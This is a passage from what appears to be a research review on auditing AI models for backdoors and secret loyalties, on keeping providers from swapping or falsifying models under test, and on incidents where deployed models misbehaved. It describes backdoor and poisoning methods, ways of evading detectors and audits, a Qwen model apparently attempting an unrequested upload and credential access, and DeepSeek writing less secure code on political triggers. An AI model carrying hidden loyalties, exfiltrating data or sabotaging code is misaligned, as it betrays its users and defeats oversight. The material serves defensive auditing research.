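- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

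The last of these resembles self-feeding. Some of the others need more control over the prompt than a hosted chat service may allow. For each technique, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts and ran each three times, at five levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the best result across all techniques and all three models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
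| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 17% |
| 5 | Both the situation and the politician | No longer a search, only a confirmation |

The 17% (five answers out of 30) came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Writing the start of an answer or a scratchpad never worked on the three main models, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. Knowing the situation but not the name did not help, which is consistent with a model that has learned to refuse the same request when it is made on behalf of anyone else.

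Thirty answers are a small sample, but the first three levels together produced no detections in 1,350 answers from the three models. This is strong evidence that these prompts don't work. However, Lamerton and Roger wrote only ten prompts for each technique and level, so better prompts might work.

Direct questions also produce false confessions, because a model under pressure may invent a hidden loyalty when the question seems to call for one. Another language model judged the answers and flagged 106 across the study, but a person who checked them confirmed only 71. After this check, the detection rate for models without the loyalty was zero. A tester who skips the check could accuse an honest provider.

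### Automated conversations with Petri

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. The auditing model acts out scenarios over several turns, and judges score the conversations for signs of misbehaviour, such as helping with terrorism. The researchers gave Petri different instructions for each level of knowledge and ran 20 audits of each model at each level.

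At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the trained models were about the same as for the untrained originals. At the fifth level, Petri's instructions described the exact kind of user to imitate. A person reading the conversations found the loyalty in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, because it too went along with extreme requests. A tester who examined only the trained model could easily mistake weak safety training for a secret loyalty.

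A better comparison keeps the scenario and changes the politician. For the 7-billion-weight model, the real politician stood out from four others on three of Petri's four scores. The five simpler techniques gave a similar result at the highest level of knowledge, with a detection rate of 18% for the real politician and 4% to 8% for the others. This comparison needs only queries and no clean copy of the model, so it is practical for a client with a specific suspicion.

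Without a specific suspicion, the tester has to try every plausible combination of beneficiary and situation. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 20 situations, with 20 audits of each pair, takes 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search impractical and suggest starting with the most plausible threats. A bank, for instance, might begin with the provider's owners and largest investors.

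The model also showed the loyalty less reliably in conversations unlike those in its training data, which partly explains why the loyalty rarely appeared in Petri's tests. A more skilled attacker could make the behavior more consistent, which would make it more dangerous but might also give an auditor more evidence to find.

### Diluted training data and a simpler backdoor

Lamerton and Roger had poisoned about 65% of the original training data, so they trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. The loyalty still appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, respectively. Detection became even rarer. No simple technique succeeded more than 3.3% of the time at the fourth level, and Petri triggered the loyalty in three of 300 audits, all at the fifth level. Each model saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, so the experiment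 tests the effect of diluting them, not whether a handful would be enough.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same base model a conventional backdoor, in which a fixed phrase about a sunset produced a fixed declaration of love for the politician. This backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach a 70% success rate. After about 1,000 examples, the conventional backdoor also fired on 21% of inputs without the phrase, and this rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples. A tester therefore has a better chance of finding such a backdoor if the attacker stops training too early.

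Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each diluted set for how concerning they were. In the 12.5% set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% set and one of three in the 3.125% set. These are small numbers, but a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned examples that look harmless.

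### What access to the weights adds

*ToxScreen* shows that finding a trigger can be hard even with the weights. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows what misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, phrases that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

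A simple look-up did better. It inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The look-up uses only the model's answers, so a tester could run it on a hosted service with about 3.6 million queries, which would cost $3,600 at $1 per thousand. But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each one where the trigger belonged. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but finding an unknown trigger is much harder.

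A high success rate doesn't prove that a candidate is a planted trigger, either. On one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer. The weights help here. Hughes and colleagues calculated how strongly the input interacts with the weights behind a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and compared this value with and without each candidate:

ρ = value with the candidate ÷ value without it

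Planted triggers usually bypass the behaviour and give a low ratio, whereas most jailbreaks do not. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false positives and nearly none of the real triggers. A tester with only query access would know that the model is easy to subvert, but not whether someone had made it so deliberately.

Other methods can recover a trigger without a list that contains it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that an earlier scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. That scanner measures how strongly a model's attention shifts towards candidate phrases. Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was adapted from, without running the suspect model. It looks for a token whose effect has changed far more than in a few clean models adapted from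 the same original. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

The tester could also retrain the suspect model. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two backdoored models for their triggers, and neither got any part right in up to 200 guesses per prompt. The researchers then rewarded a model for short guesses that made it misbehave. After some training, it abruptly began to output the real trigger. A client with only query access can't do this training.

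Access to a model's internal activity can also improve the screening of individual inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model that misbehaved only when a biography showed that the user was a software engineer. Its detector was nearly perfect and also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors.

These results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily such methods can read a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the researchers trained it in. An attacker who knows the method can also train a backdoor to evade it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training penalty, the method recovered none of the triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. None of the studies described here ran these weight-based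 methods on Lamerton and Roger's models, so it is unknown how much they would help against a secret loyalty.

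## Making sure the tested model is the one the client gets

Every query test assumes that the model answering the tester will also answer the client. But a dishonest provider can recognise the tester and answer from a clean model, change a few revealing answers during the test, or pass the test honestly and swap the model afterwards. Even with an excellent detector, the tester would then learn nothing about the service the client uses.

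A similar case in online advertising involves Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements by keyword. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The library looked clean to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

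A tester can be harder to recognise if it signs up as an ordinary customer and mixes its queries with normal traffic. This works less well for methods with conspicuous queries, such as MNTD and BProm, which need safeguards that work even if the provider recognises the tester.

### Swapping the model after an honest test

In their 2024 paper on manipulated audits, Godinot and colleagues analyse a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then switches models. The new model has to repeat every answer the auditor has already received, because the auditor could ask the same questions again. On all other inputs, the provider can change the answers as far as its type of model allows.

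The audit measures a fairness gap, which is the share of people in one group who get a positive answer minus the share in another group. The gap lies between −1 and 1. If the provider's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the distance between the lowest and highest gap it could switch to is

2 − (share of group A that the auditor asked about + share of group B that the auditor asked about)

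An auditor who asks about 10% of each group leaves the provider a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the audit rules out little. The formula depends on how many people the auditor asks about, not which ones, so no method of choosing them can beat random selection. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can fit any audit set while staying accurate elsewhere, as large neural networks often can.

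Simpler models are easier to audit. In experiments with three collections of personal records, the auditor queried 10% of each. Linear models left the provider very little room on the two larger collections, while the most flexible models left a range of almost 2 on two of the three. This helps an auditor only if they know which type of model the provider uses.

The theorem concerns what the provider can do after the test, so B3D and DeBackdoor may still be better than random sampling at finding a backdoor in a fixed model. A change made after the test is even harder to detect when it adds a backdoor than when it affects fairness. Moving a group average requires changing many answers, but adding a backdoor changes answers only on triggered inputs. The tester has probably never queried any of those, so repeating the old queries would not reveal the change.

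### Hiding the questions from the provider

R²esPIR, a protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues published in August 2026, addresses the problem of a provider altering its answers during an audit. It uses private information retrieval, a way to look up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the entry it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies the list by the database without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the entry.

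The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate inputs, such as 2,000 loan applications. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws 400 applications at random, retrieves only the answers for those, and calculates the fairness gap from them. The provider does not know which 400 the auditor uses.

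In an ordinary audit, a provider that knows the questions has to change at least

(true gap − allowed gap) × (number of people from the smaller group in the audit)

answers to pass. If the audit covers 200 people from each group, the provider can hide an excess of 0.01 by changing two answers. When the questions are hidden, it has to spread its changes over the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample can show a larger gap than the full set. The following number of changes is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

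(true gap − allowed gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ n)) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the audit sample and N is its size in the candidate set.

Someone still has to notice the changes. The auditor therefore includes canaries, which are inputs whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from querying the provider's public service. If the provider alters a fraction r of its answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, then k canaries expose it with probability

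1 − (1 − qr)^k

The table shows three of the seven settings that Godinot and colleagues examined. In each, the provider wants to hide half of its fairness gap and the auditor has 50 canaries.

| Task and groups | Answers changed, questions known | Answers changed, questions hidden | Provider caught, questions known | Provider caught, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
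| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider changes four times as many answers because the candidate set is twice the size of the audit sample and, to be safe, the provider removes its whole fairness gap instead of half. The chance of catching the provider only about doubles, since that depends on the fraction of answers changed. A provider that skipped the safety margin would change about the same fraction as in an ordinary audit, but would fail the fairness test roughly half the time.

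Each retrieval takes about a millisecond from a database of 128 kilobytes, 0.12 seconds from one gigabyte and 3.6 seconds from eight. A million traffic-sign labels would occupy about 750 kilobytes, so retrieval would be fast and most of the computation would go into running the model on every candidate.

Godinot and colleagues expect the protocol to work for other measures if the auditor can bound the effect of changing one answer, but they tested it only on fairness. It is probably poorly suited to backdoors, because a provider can hide one by falsifying only the answers to triggered inputs. If 10 of 100,000 candidates contain the trigger, 50 randomly chosen canaries have about a 0.5% chance of including one. The fixed candidate set also rules out searches such as B3D and AEVA, which use earlier answers to choose each query.

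A stronger version would have the provider run its model on encrypted queries. The tester could then search freely, because the provider couldn't tell a suspected trigger from an ordinary input. Godinot and colleagues consider this too restrictive for now, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Markers that reveal a changed model

A client can check for later tampering by sending inputs whose answers are likely to change if anyone alters the model. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier gives an odd image a score of 0.36 for "stop" and 0.35 for "speed limit". If someone retrains the model and the "stop" score falls by 0.02 while the "speed limit" score rises by 0.02, the answer changes. A clear photograph with a score of 0.95 for "stop" would still get the same answer after a shift of that size.

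*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares several ways of making markers, which are inputs whose predicted class is likely to change if the model is altered. One is to change an ordinary image slightly until it lies near the boundary between two classes. Another is to set every pixel at random to black or white. Training barely constrains how the model classifies these random images because they are so unlike its training data, so the class boundaries near them move easily when the model changes.

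If tampering changes the answer to each marker independently with probability p, then s markers will detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. When p is 50%, seven markers give a 99% chance of detection. When p is 1%, the same chance requires 459 markers. In a test on handwritten digits, adding a backdoor changed the answers to about 45% of random black-and-white images but only about 5% of ordinary test images. Ten random images would therefore detect the change more than 99% of the time, compared with about 42% for ten ordinary images.

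Markers can fail to detect small changes to a model. When Le Merrer and Trédan set only the very smallest weights of a digit classifier to zero, none of their markers changed, and at one setting even its accuracy on the 10,000 test images stayed the same.

He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from the same year, start from a natural image and adjust it to maximise

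S = sum of the squares of ∂fᵢ(W, x) ÷ ∂wⱼ over all scores i and weights j

The derivative measures how much score fᵢ changes when weight wⱼ changes slightly. A limit on the adjustment keeps the image looking normal, so the provider can't easily recognise it as a test. He et al. then choose a few images that together activate as many of the network's units as possible, because a weight attached to an inactive unit can change without affecting the answer.

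These images were tested on a face recogniser with a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses. When only the predicted label was checked, testing with one image missed the tampering 5.93% of the time, testing with two missed it 0.22% of the time, and testing with three never missed it in 10,000 trials. For a traffic-sign classifier altered to read stop signs as 100 km/h signs, testing with one image missed the change 2.2% of the time. There were no false alarms, because an unchanged model that always gives the same answer to the same input will pass the check. If a service's answers to the same input vary between requests, checking which model it is running requires a statistical test.

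Both papers assume that the person checking the service has a trusted copy of the original model, as a company does when it uploads its own model to a rented server. Making sensitive samples requires the original's weights, but random black-and-white markers require only its answers. A client without a trusted original could therefore record the service's answers during the test and send the same markers later from its own account. A changed answer would show that the model being served differs from the one tested, though a legitimate update would have the same effect.

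This check fails if the provider remembers the markers and repeats its old answers. Holding some markers back doesn't help, because the client has no recorded answers to those markers to compare new ones with. The client needs a way to hold the provider to one model, even for inputs that nobody has sent yet.

### Committing to a model

Before the test, the provider can publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it. However, the commitment alone doesn't show that the provider uses those weights to answer queries.

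A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The traffic-sign service could return each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer for that photograph. The tester and the client would check their proofs against the same commitment, so the provider could not use a different model for each of them.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the systems it covers into proofs of inference, testing and training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes audits that certify a single property of the training process.

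| Proof of | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The committed model gives this answer to this input | The model may have a backdoor |
| Testing | The committed model gets this score on the declared test set | It may behave differently on other inputs |
| Training | The declared procedure, applied to the committed data, produced this model | The data may contain poisoned examples |
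| One training property | Training met a particular condition, such as adding enough noise to protect privacy | Anything outside that condition |

If the committed classifier contains Gu and colleagues' backdoor, it will classify a stop sign that has a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, and the provider can attach a valid proof to that answer. The proof shows that the committed classifier produced the answer, not that the classifier is safe, so the client still needs to test it for backdoors.

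Proofs of inference prevent one kind of attack, in which the provider runs a signature check outside the neural network. The weights are secret, but the calculation that a proof covers is public, so anyone who read the calculation's description could see an extra check. The attacker would have to hide the backdoor in the weights instead.

A proof of training rules out tampering with the finished weights, such as Zeng and colleagues' edit, but not data poisoning. It also needs to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor by choosing them. A system called ZkAudit allows some checks on the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the results of further calculations without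 seeing the private dataset or weights. They could use this to look for suspicious training examples, if they knew what to look for.

### What proofs cost

Proofs for image classifiers are slow to make but quick to check. Peng and colleagues report that a system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one answer from a classifier with 15 million weights, and 0.06 seconds to check the proof. Making proofs at that speed is far too slow for a car that needs an answer as it approaches a junction.

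For language models, proving time depends heavily on the hardware and the proof system. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of 16 tokens on ordinary processors took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a proof system that runs on graphics cards, on a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it reveals and checks only the values along a path through the network, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and they expose some of the weights.

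Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token exchange would take 15 to 24 seconds. This is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a better graphics card. Unlike zkLLM, Sable does not yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve, a rival system, does keep them secret and reaches a similar speed on a different type of model.

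Proving a whole training run takes far more computation because it involves so many steps. Peng and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for adapting language models with up to 13 billion weights, needs up to 600 seconds for each training example. At that rate, the 60,000 examples in Lamerton and Roger's training set would take up to 417 days, even if the model saw each only once. Replicated training, in which several providers repeat the same steps, could take less computation, but the providers would need to see the weights and data.

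A more limited kind of training proof takes much less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed training score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving a 512-token challenge took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the larger model would take about another half hour. As with an ordinary accuracy test, however, a good score on the chosen inputs is weak evidence against a backdoor.

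Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A protected area of a processor can run the model and confirm which software is running there. Peng and colleagues note that the client then has to trust the manufacturer, and that attackers can sometimes learn secrets from such hardware indirectly.

### Answers now, proofs later

The provider doesn't have to prove every answer immediately. In *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), clients receive answers with a lightweight cryptographic record that prevents the provider from changing the query afterwards. An auditor later picks a random sample of the recorded answers, and the provider proves that the committed model produced them. The client's part took 0.23 seconds. The audit took 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million weights.

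Franzese and colleagues designed this method to check fairness across groups, which needs only a fixed-size sample, however many queries the service has answered. Random sampling is much less useful against a rare backdoor. If the provider falsified one answer in a million, a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including a falsified answer. The client would do better to ask for proofs of answers that caused harm or made no sense.

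Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built Arc, a system for investigating particular answers. Arc gives the client a short receipt that ties an answer to the model and its training data. If the client later disputes the answer, several computers investigate it together without revealing the private data to one another, and the receipt stops anyone from substituting a different model or dataset. The investigation can look for the training examples that most influenced the answer, which might lead to poisoned ones. This would help a bank trace an inexplicable loan approval, but only after it had made the loan.

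### When the provider knows the test data

A valid proof of a test score can still mislead if the provider knew the test data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims. An auditor requires the insurer's model to be highly accurate on a set of past claims. If the insurer sees that set before committing to its model, it can prepare training data that make the model answer correctly on those claims and reject almost all others. It can then give a valid proof that it followed the training procedure and that the model reached the required accuracy.

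Luck and colleagues demonstrated this on six standard collections of records, mainly with decision trees. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. They also made models that looked almost perfectly fair in the audit but were almost completely unfair in use. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data regularly failed to reveal the manipulation.

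Luck and colleagues' review, released in July 2026, covers nine papers on cryptographic certification and finds six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as designed. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggest using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography is sound. The proofs are valid for the audit data, but an auditor wants to know how the model will behave on unseen data.

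Their remedy is to change the order of events. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and the provider proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and tests n examples. It passes the model if the measured error is no more than t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is then at most

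2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and δ at 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07%. So if t is 5%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error of at most 9%. Halving δ takes four times as many examples. The auditor can't reuse the data once a provider has seen it, so every audit needs thousands of new labelled examples.

Fresh test data doesn't protect every certificate. Luck and colleagues also defeated a proof that training had protected people's privacy, by duplicating some people's records before training. Fresh test data would not have prevented this, because the attack changed the training data, which the provider had to supply itself.

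A certificate of accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, even if the accuracy was measured on fresh data, because a model with a rarely triggered backdoor can still be accurate. In a backdoor test, the provider has to commit to its model and answer all the test queries before it learns which answers it must prove came from that model.

Proving every answer would be impractical. At 88.3 seconds per proof, the 200,000 queries that Model X-ray needs would take 204 days, and a DeBackdoor search of a 43-class service would take almost 39 years. Spot checks take much less time. Suppose the backdoor's target class takes up most of Model X-ray's maps, and the provider has to falsify a tenth of its answers to make the maps look normal. By the same formula as for markers, 44 randomly chosen proofs would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one false answer, and they would take about 65 minutes to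 produce. If the provider could hide the backdoor by falsifying only 20 answers, 44 proofs would have about a 0.4% chance of exposing one. The tester should therefore also ask for proofs of the answers that most affect its verdict, such as those for the best candidate triggers.

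## What has been observed in services already in use

A client can use statistics to check which model a provider is running, even if the provider offers no proof. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for companies that host Llama, a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes. An auditor with enough hardware can run the published weights and compare the outputs with those of the hosted service.

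### Comparing a service with the published weights

A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. A single mismatch therefore proves nothing. Gao and colleagues collect many answers from each side and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They then calculate

distance = A + B − 2C

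A is the average number of matches between two answers from the published weights, B is the average for two answers from the service, and C is the average for one answer from each. If A, B and C are all 6, the distance is 0. If A and B are 6 but C is 5, the distance is 2.

The measured distance differs from zero by chance even when the models are identical. To estimate how much, the auditor pools the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service is not running the published model as released. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. The test cannot distinguish two models that use each token equally often at each position but combine the tokens differently, because the distance between them is also zero.

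Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with a hidden watermark or with weights stored at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. The rate was much lower when the precision fell only from 32 bits to 16. The test always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

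"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, run for less than $1 each. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of Meta's weights. Chance alone would produce one or two alarms if all 31 services were faithful. If the test detected about 77% of altered services, probably about 13 were altered. Some services' outputs were further from those of Meta's weights than a completely different language model's would have been.

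These differences are good evidence that some providers were not serving exactly what clients expected, but very weak evidence of backdoors. The test gives the same alarm if a provider lowers the model's numerical precision to save money, adds a watermark to recognise its own output, or makes a mistake in the settings that control how the model picks tokens.

The test could still catch a careless reseller who trained a backdoor into Llama, because that training might change the model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. But an attacker can limit such changes by adding a penalty during training for drifting from normal behaviour, as Lamerton and Roger did. The test also can't reveal a backdoor in the published weights themselves,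 because a service running those weights unchanged would pass.

A provider can also hide a swap by sending only some queries to another model. If it diverts a random share r of queries, the distance is r² times that of a full swap. At r = 10%, the distance is a hundredth as large, so the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers, which might cost $100 instead of $1.

Zhang and colleagues later checked unofficial resellers, and 11 of 24 connections failed the check. This suggests that the problem did not end in 2024, although they used a different method and tested a less reputable part of the market. Gao and colleagues' test is also useful without published weights, because a client can compare a service's answers with its earlier ones to see whether the language model has changed noticeably since the tester examined it.

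### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026, an incident led to public suspicion that a widely used model had a backdoor. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a security test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model has been downloaded more than three million times since 24 August. Many users run it on their own computers, but clients of hosted services may encounter such models too. Cohere notes that Chinese models handled more than 30% of requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

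*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the computer had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before the upload attempt, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection, so no data got out.

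The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload was a leftover from training or a deliberate attempt to call home. Reuters published the news worldwide the same day in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, according to Cornelißen.

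This is weak evidence of a backdoor. The backdoors in most experiments work nearly every time the trigger appears, so a trigger in Cohere's prompt should have worked on the second run too. A backdoor that fires at random, once in 100,000 calls or less often, would fit the observation better. But so would harmless behavior learned in training, if Alibaba had trained the model on tasks that involved saving files to Alibaba's cloud storage. At a rate of once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing even one more case.

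Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them contained an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to steal credentials. In another test, Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watch list rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file service.

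Part of the second increase arose because a download command needs an address, so adding the option produced more addresses of every kind. Among completions with an address, the share whose address was on the watch list rose only from about an eighth to a quarter. The preference for an Alibaba service still needs explaining, but training on Alibaba's systems could have produced it without any intent to take users' data.

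Cohere sells competing models, so it had a commercial interest in the result. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that AI developers criticised the experiment within hours as limited, flawed and subject to a conflict of interest. That conflict is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it does not explain the recorded command.

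### Replaying the command 64 times

The security company Check Point repeated part of the test three days later. Its post, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), responded to the suspicion that the model had a backdoor. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, explains that Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the destination, then let it finish. In 64 replays, the model produced 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local network addresses and others that were invalid.

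If each replay named one host, no single host can have appeared in more than 13 replays, about 20% of the total. This is fairly strong evidence against a backdoor that sends data to one fixed address whenever this kind of command begins. A second experiment started earlier in the command. Swapping the order of two download tools, curl and wget, in a check for installed tools changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network. This sensitivity to an irrelevant detail fits a confused agent better than a carefully trained backdoor, though attackers can build unreliable backdoors.

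The replays can't measure how often the model starts an upload that nobody asked for, because in both experiments it had already begun using a tool. Check Point acknowledges this limit. A backdoor might also make the model decide to upload data but leave the destination to chance, although that would be of little use to an attacker who wanted the data.

Check Point also has a commercial interest. It sells security products for AI agents, so it stands to gain if companies conclude that any agent may behave like this and needs monitoring. Its count of 52 hosts may still be right, but a replication by a party that sells neither models nor security products would be more convincing.

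Wes, who writes for a threat-intelligence newsletter, concludes that companies should not give the model broad freedom to act until someone investigates further, even though nobody has proved that it has a backdoor. This seems right, because an agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, and removing that permission prevents uploads whether the cause is malice or a mistake.

### Political terms and insecure code

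The Qwen incident had no known trigger. An earlier finding looks more like a backdoor, because particular words seemed to change the model's behaviour. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China.

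TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes how CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. CrowdStrike scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The sensitive terms, which were unrelated to the programming, included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

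The Hacker News (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words. The rate rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told the model it was working for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Some coverage, including VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, rounded up this 43% relative increase. VentureBeat also reports that the model refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though its reasoning contained plans for valid answers.

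The Tibet figure is less certain than the total of 30,250 tests suggests, because each configuration had only 250. If the 19% also comes from 250 tests, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce one or two increases this large among 120 configurations with no real effect. VentureBeat describes the increase as "up to" 50%, so the Tibet result was probably among the largest. Chance is a less likely explanation if the increases were concentrated among the politically sensitive terms, as CrowdStrike reports. A tester who had chosen the wording in advance would need about 410 answers with the term and 410 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%.

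The Tibet prompt also changes two things at once by mentioning both a sensitive place and an industrial control system. A fairer comparison would use the same prompt with an uncontroversial place name.

The effect, if real, may not be deliberate. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on these topics. CrowdStrike suggests a form of "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. Training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line could have taught it to associate certain names with something negative, which then affected its code. This would be close to what Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted.

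The low rate of vulnerable code is also evidence against a conventional backdoor. The model wrote vulnerable code in just over a quarter of the Tibet tests, whereas most planted backdoors work more than 95% of the time. The low rate does not rule out sabotage, because an attacker might prefer an occasional flaw that is harder to notice. But CrowdStrike's explanation requires only that the model had political training, and the refusals are independent evidence that it did.

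According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, CrowdStrike, which also sells security products, stressed that the trigger words make the code less secure only on average. It added that other language models may have similar biases and said it hoped publication would encourage more research. All the numbers here come from CrowdStrike's own tests of one model, so they do not show whether other laboratories would find the same effect or whether later DeepSeek models share it.

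Whatever the cause of the weakness, a Tibetan organisation that used the model for programming could have received less secure code than other customers. Its tester could check for this with query access alone, by sending the same coding tasks with and without the organisation's name and location. Unlike a search for an unknown trigger, this requires only a few hundred answers for each wording.

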